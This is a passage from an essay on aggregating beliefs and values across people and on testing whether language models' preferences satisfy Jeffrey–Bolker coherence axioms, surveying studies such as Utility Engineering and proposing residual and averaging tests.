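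Economists are still working on the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a group may have to ignore some of its members even if it can depart from Savage's theory to accommodate their beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) has an example with two politicians who consider the same range of probabilities reasonable, from 0.2 to 0.8. Their agreement on a policy can still be spurious, because they have different tastes and rely on different probabilities within that range. The paper proposes that the group respect agreement between people with the same tastes. For instance, a reform might be worth 30 to both politicians in one state and −70 in the other, which makes it worth adopting only if the good state has a probability above 0.7. If one politician puts this probability at 0.6 and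 the other at 0.3, both reject the reform, and the group would respect their agreement.

Discounting spurious agreement seems right, but it doesn't justify averaging arrows. In the example with A, B and C, Ann and Bob disagree about how probable A and B are, but this doesn't affect which of the two they would rather have. If each proposition is equally good for them however it comes true, they both genuinely prefer A to B.

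A learner also can't tell from people's rankings alone which agreements are spurious, so it again needs separate evidence about their probabilities.

### Pooling beliefs and values separately

Another reply is to respect unanimity only about final outcomes, and to let the group form its own view of what is likely. Broome once defended this approach, which economists call ex post. But Bolker's algebra has no complete worlds to use as final outcomes. A learner could instead use propositions when each one seems equally good to each person however it comes true, but it would have to verify that they meet this condition.

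In the earlier example, A was worth 10 to Ann, B was worth 10 to Bob, and each was 90% confident of getting the 10. Suppose a plan will lead to A or B, and the alternative to the plan is worth 7 to each of them. If the learner stops too early, it averages their probabilities, averages their values and multiplies the averages.

- If it treats "A or B" as a single outcome, the plan is worth 9, and the group chooses the plan.
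- If it treats A and B as separate outcomes, each has an average probability of 0.5 and an average value of 5. The plan is now worth 5, and the group chooses the alternative.
- Suppose A divides into a jackpot worth 200 to Ann and a remainder worth nothing to her, while Bob gets nothing from either. Given A, Ann thinks the jackpot has a probability of 0.05 and Bob thinks 0.95. Its average probability is then (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) / 2 = 0.07 and its average value is 100, so it contributes 7. B contributes another 2.5, and at 9.5 the group chooses the plan again.

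Neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind at any step. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, call such reversals "flipping" and warn that they may continue for as long as the analysis keeps getting more detailed. *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* finds that every Pareto optimal rule of this kind is unstable. Partition invariance rules out these reversals for a single person, but not for a group that pools beliefs and values separately. This is a serious drawback for a learner that plans to start with coarse questions and add details later.

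The group could settle its beliefs first, for instance by averaging everyone's probabilities. Mongin uses an urn example to show why even this can go badly wrong. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 0.1, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both say 0.1, the average is 0.1, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

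*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same difficulty for Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, since people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the others know. The problem in the urn example disappears once Ann and Bob hear each other's answers. An AI system that serves several people should therefore tell each person what the others know before it averages anything. It could also use its own probabilities where it has better evidence than they do. For any disagreements that remain, the system has to choose between respecting every unanimous preference and being coherent.

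### Feedback from many raters

Developers of language models usually make this choice without noticing, by fitting a single reward model to many people's comparisons. If the people in Mongin's example compared a chatbot's answers, nearly all would pick the answer in favor of the bridge. The reward model would give that answer a high score, but the score would not show that half the raters hoped for the end of a way of life that the other half wanted to keep.

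Recent work on feedback from diverse raters mostly concerns differences in values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that methods designed to respect diversity can still select one answer as the target when people would have accepted several. Differences in belief get less attention. Dandekar and colleagues, who studied raters' expectations of a self-driving car, suggest better ways of informing raters before they judge. This would also help with groups, since raters with the same accurate information about the car are less likely to agree for opposite reasons. They leave testing whether better information improves a full training run to future work.

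Some of the disagreement may not reflect anyone's values or beliefs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. In its experiments on two data sets, removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by 13.2 points and reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters raters this way removes noise, but may also exclude people who are torn between values or unsure of the facts. Asking raters what they expect to happen, as well as what they prefer, would help distinguish these cases.

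## Checking whether a language model's preferences are coherent

Researchers can test the axioms directly on a language model because it can answer far more questions than a person would have patience for. If a model is going to act for the software manager, it matters whether its choices express one set of values or depend on how someone words the question. Most existing tests mainly check that a model's preferences aren't circular, but Jeffrey's theory also allows tests of how the desirability of a proposition relates to the desirability of the different ways it could be true.

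### From axioms to tests

For any propositions A and B, A can be true either with B or without it, so the averaging axiom requires V(A) to lie between V(A and B) and V(A and not-B). This is the weakest test, and it needs only a ranking. A model fails it if it ranks "the release ships this week" above both "the release ships this week with a serious bug" and "the release ships this week without a serious bug".

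A stricter test also asks the model for p, the probability of B given A, and calculates a residual:

residual = V(A) − [p × V(A and B) + (1 − p) × V(A and not-B)]

A coherent model has a residual of zero. Suppose a model rates shipping with a bug at −2 and shipping without one at 2, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to a shipped release containing the bug. If it rates "the release ships this week" at 0, the residual is 0 − [0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2] = 0, and it passes. If it rates that proposition at 1.2, the residual is 1.2 and it fails, although it passes the weakest test because 1.2 lies between −2 and 2.

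We need the stated probability to tell that the rating of 1.2 is a mistake. A model that gave the bug a 0.2 chance should rate the release at 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.2. Every rating between −2 and 2 fits some probability, so without a stated probability, a single split can only reveal a mistake if the rating is outside that range.

Overlapping splits reveal more. The release and the bug give four cases, which combine into 15 possible propositions, each with its own desirability. If the model is coherent, all 15 follow from seven numbers, namely the desirabilities of the four cases and three of their probabilities (the fourth is whatever remains). That leaves eight independent ways for the ratings to conflict. To find a conflict, we can rearrange the averaging formula to get the relative probability of two incompatible propositions X and Y:

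P(X) / P(Y) = [V(X or Y) − V(Y)] / [V(X) − V(X or Y)]

Suppose the model gives the four cases the manager's original values of 2, 1, −1 and −2. It also rates "the release ships this week" at 0, "no serious bug" at 1.5 and "a serious bug" at −1.5. By the formula, these ratings imply that all four cases are equally probable, so "the release doesn't ship this week" must also be rated 0. If the model rates it at 0.5, this implies that an unshipped release is three times as likely to have no serious bug as to have one. Each rating lies between the values of its cases, but no set of probabilities fits all the ratings. We can find this contradiction without asking the model for any probabilities.

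### Utilities from forced choices

Much recent work on this question builds on or disputes *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short texts, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They show a model two of these as observations about the state of the world, ask which implied state it would prefer, and allow only the answers A and B. Each text leaves nearly everything else about the world open, so these are propositions in Jeffrey's sense, and the question is close to asking which news the model would rather hear.

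The study covered 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered each selected question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each text as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

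probability of choosing x over y = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²])

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The researchers concentrated on pairs whose order was still unclear, and needed only about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs. They used the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices on other pairs. For GPT-4o, 92% of the predictions were right, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

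Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, two properties that Bolker's axioms also require. As a sign of completeness, they measured how one-sided the 20 answers to a question were, and found that more capable models were more decisive. To test transitivity, they drew random sets of three texts and counted circular preferences. These became rarer as models grew, and occurred in less than 1% of the sets for the largest models.

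They also tested expected utility by including lotteries with stated probabilities among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This mostly tests von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, because the text gives the probabilities, so the model doesn't need beliefs of its own.

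Other options left the probabilities unstated. One was a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election, which amounts to a disjunction of victories by individual candidates. Mazeika and colleagues report that its utility was roughly the probability-weighted average of the candidates' utilities. This comes closest to a test of averaging, but the probabilities have to be the model's own. If they are someone else's, neither a match nor a mismatch shows whether the model is coherent.

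A third check used 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob works hard for a promotion and has a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. More capable models gave starting points, such as Bob working hard, values closer to the probability-weighted average of the values they gave the outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce Bob's chances. Jeffrey's formula would average the values of "Bob works hard and is promoted" and "Bob works hard and burns out", but the study used the values of the promotion and the burnout by themselves. A model that values a promotion more when Bob has earned it could therefore fail this check and still be coherent.

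No published study appears to test averaging on plain disjunctions of outcomes, or to test impartiality at all. Such a test would need careful wording, because "You receive a kayak or a horse" sounds as if you can choose, which would make it worth about as much as the better of the two. It would be safer to say that exactly one of two things has happened and that nobody knows which.

To test impartiality, researchers would need two texts that the model ranks equally, plus a worse one and a better one to join to each. In the manager's example, Wednesday and Thursday were the equal pair, and the cancellation and Monday were the other two.

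### The problem of scale

The residual requires numerical desirabilities, and fitted utilities are not a safe substitute because their spacing comes from an assumption about noise, not from Jeffrey's averaging formula. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the simplest form of this assumption. It fits a Thurstonian model to 12,500 comparisons and sets σ to 1 for every item, so a given choice frequency always corresponds to the same difference in utility.

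Suppose a model chooses a clean release over "the release ships this week" 92% of the time, and chooses "the release ships this week" over a release with a bug 76% of the time. If σ is 1 for every option, the differences in utility are 2 and 1. If the buggy release has utility 0, then "the release ships this week" has utility 1 and the clean release has utility 3. If the model assigns the bug a probability of 0.5, the utility of "the release ships this week" should be 1.5, the average of 0 and 3, so the residual is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

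Now suppose that the model is steadier about clean releases than buggy ones, with a σ of 0.5 for the clean release, 1 for "the release ships this week" and 2 for the buggy release. The same two frequencies now both give a difference of 1.58, so shipping is exactly halfway between its clean and buggy cases and the residual is zero. Comparing the clean release directly with the buggy one could help to decide between the two assumptions, because the model should choose the clean release 98% of the time under the first and 94% under the second. But 20 answers are far too few to tell these rates apart.

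The problem gets worse as a model becomes more decisive. If it always chooses the option it ranks higher, we can learn the order of the options from its choices, but not the distances between them. The fitting procedure still produces distances, but its own settings determine them.

So a large residual may only show that the scale is wrong. A small residual is more informative, since a scale with arbitrary spacing would be unlikely to match the averages across many lotteries. The results of Mazeika and colleagues are therefore some evidence that their scale captures more than the order of the options, at least for the more capable models.

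Asking the model for ratings avoids the assumption about noise, but it doesn't guarantee the right scale either. In the manager's second set of numbers, with c = 1/4, a clean release had a rating of 1.33, a shipped bug −4 and the release as a whole 0. If a model gave these ratings and a probability of 0.5 for the bug, its residual would be 1.33, even though it would rank all propositions as the manager does. With a probability of 0.25, the residual would be 0. Because we can always use one stated probability to choose the scale, a test of coherence needs at least two.

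The test with overlapping splits does not have this weakness, because changing c multiplies the implied probability ratios by factors that cancel out, but it still needs meaningful numbers. I would start with the weakest test and the impartiality test. They use only the order of propositions, so a failure that persists over many repetitions can't be an effect of the scale.

### Are there stable preferences to test?

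A model's choices might be consistent only because of how researchers ask the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited a result from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favored some countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

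Mazeika and colleagues found that models often express indifference by always choosing the same letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a tie, which improved the predictions for a wide range of models. But Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both orders, and the unequal values remained on the four-point scale.

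GPT-4o may have weak preferences that it expresses only when forced, or its training may have taught it to declare all lives equal whatever its other choices suggest. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. But ties are essential to the impartiality axiom, so a study of that axiom should offer a neutral option and compare the results with those from forced choices.

Khan and colleagues also found that reversing the order of survey answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. But Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into other languages or relabeled the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) accepts that preferences can survive such changes in form, but reports that deployment context reshapes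 them. A ranking that is stable in a bare prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what the model prefers when deployed as, say, a company's release assistant.

The original method still works on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examined choices between portfolios and found transitivity scores from 0.957 to a perfect 1.

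Stricter tests make models' preferences look less coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, ordered from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it chose each version over the statement at least as often as it chose any less attractive version.

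| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the more attractive one about 97% of the time on average. Their choices did not stay consistent with this order when they compared the versions with other things. Reasoning made every version of GPT-5.4 more consistent, but not GLM-4.5. The largest GPT-5.4 was less consistent than Mini.

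Bolker's axioms don't require a model to find any particular version more attractive, but they rule out circular preferences, such as preferring version 5 to version 4, version 4 to some other statement, and that statement to version 5. Ajayi and colleagues' test is stricter, because a fall from 95% to 90% between two versions counts as a failure even though the model clearly prefers both to the other statement. A curve that never falls also fitted most of the results closely. The pass rates therefore make circular preferences look more common than they are, but they also show that a curve can fit well overall despite many local reversals.

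In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether such reversals could be noise around a single ranking. If the noise is equal for every item, a model that chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, the violations of this rule were larger than such noise could explain.

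The fit in *Utility Engineering* is more flexible because each text has its own σ, so it can violate this condition without any circular preferences. But it can't account for circular majority preferences, and some were circular. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman over the athlete.

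Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several consistent rankings and answer from different ones on different occasions. Allowing up to five rankings often gave better predictions of new comparisons than allowing only one. If a model does have several rankings, each could satisfy Bolker's axioms while the pooled answers violate them, as with a group of people who disagree. However, several rankings need not mean several sets of values. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one because it was confused about Denver's population. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons together could look like several rankings.

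*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) allows for noise by testing whether a model's choices among seven moral principles agree with some fixed order at least half the time for every pair of principles, and then at least 90% of the time. Researchers could test averaging in the same way by deciding beforehand how often a model may rank a proposition above all of its cases or below all of them.

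### Checking the probabilities

A residual is only as reliable as the probability in it, so it makes sense to check the model's probabilities separately. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues ask a model to forecast logically related events. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. If one event implies another, it can't be more probable than the other. For any two events P and Q, the probability of P plus the probability of Q must equal the probability of "P or Q" plus the probability of "P and Q". Other checks cover conditional probabilities, which the residual needs.

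Andrews (2026) summarizes the results in *Revealed Rationality*. The violations were substantial even for models that reason at length, and more consistent models made more accurate forecasts. Andrews also describes a check that covers every implication of the probability axioms at once. A computer searches for the set of bets, with stakes adding up to $1, that guarantees the largest profit against the model's stated probabilities. That profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. Suppose a model gives a serious bug a probability of 0.5 and no serious bug 0.6. Someone could sell the model a bet on each outcome that pays 50 cents if it wins. They would collect 25 cents for the first bet and 30 cents for the second, then pay out 50 cents whatever happens, for a profit of 5 cents.

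A similar calculation would work for desirabilities. Suppose a model has rated the four cases of the release and all their combinations. For each combination E, averaging requires that

sum over the cases in E of P(case) × [V(case) − V(E)] = 0

Since the ratings are known, a computer can quickly find the probabilities that come closest to satisfying all the equations. The remaining error shows how far the ratings are from coherence. Researchers can then compare the fitted probabilities with the model's stated probabilities.

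Tests that combine beliefs and values are still rare. Andrews proposes testing for Savage-style expected utility by having a model divide a budget among assets that pay out in different states, and notes that such tests on language models "appear not to exist". Related evidence is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. According to Andrews, Yamin and colleagues found in 2026 that stated probabilities didn't fully explain models' choices in other tasks. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Andrews reports that it found widespread violations, but fewer when models reasoned for longer.

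### What a failure shows

A failed test can have several causes, which call for different responses. If the cause is noise, repeating the question and averaging the answers should shrink the residual toward zero. If the model switches between rankings, its answers should form clusters that are each internally consistent. Averaging would hide these clusters, and a user who gets only one answer can't tell which ranking it came from.

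The model may also have no belief that connects its answers. When it rates "the release ships this week" at 1.2, it may be assuming that a release that ships is in working order, and consider bugs only when a question mentions them. It would then have given the rating without considering the question it answered with 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues mention a similar problem with what a model already takes for granted. For example, a model that believes someone has already cured cancer would place little value on news of a cure. Researchers can reduce these problems by stating the background in every prompt and asking for the ratings and the probability together. If the residual then disappears, the earlier failure came from which possibilities the model considered rather than from a conflict in its values.

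A residual that survives all this might make the model exploitable. Suppose an AI system values things in thousands of dollars. A clean release is worth 2 to it, a buggy one −2 and no release 0. It gives the bug a probability of 0.5 but values the release as a whole at 1.2. Someone could offer it these trades, each of which it considers good or fair:

- It pays 1.1 for the release to ship.
- If there is no bug, it accepts 2.1 to cancel the release. If there is a bug, it pays 1.9 to cancel it.
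- It takes an even bet that wins 2 if there is a bug and loses 2 if there isn't.

The system ends up with −1.1 + 2.1 − 2 = −1 if there is no bug and −1.1 − 1.9 + 2 = −1 if there is one. The release is canceled either way, and the system has lost $1,000. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues constructed bets and sequences of trades that cause such losses in actual language models.

The exploitation argument requires someone who can sell the release and cancel it, a system that will bet at its stated probability, and money that is worth the same to the system whether or not there is a bug. These conditions don't hold for most of the texts in *Utility Engineering*. For example, nobody can sell a model a 10% fall in global poverty and then buy it back. Sceptics conclude that exploitation arguments don't apply to such preferences, and that even where trades are possible, a small or avoidable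 loss may not matter.

One reply is that preferences also guide deliberation. A system that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x could waste time changing its mind over and over, even if no one offered it a trade. This argument applies to circular preferences, but a system with a residual of 1.2 can rank its options without going in circles. Another reply is that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency, and bets are only a way to expose it. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) examines this idea in Jeffrey's own philosophy and defends him against the charge that a decision theory like his can't tell anyone what they ought to do.

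For averaging, the reply from inconsistency seems better. Suppose the system must choose between shipping and an alternative worth 0.5. If someone asks about the release as a whole, it values shipping at 1.2 and ships. If someone asks about the two cases, its numbers average 0 and it waits. The manager has a reason to object even if nobody bets against the system, because the decision depends on how someone divided up the question. But removing the conflict wouldn't make the decision a good one. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs or goals.
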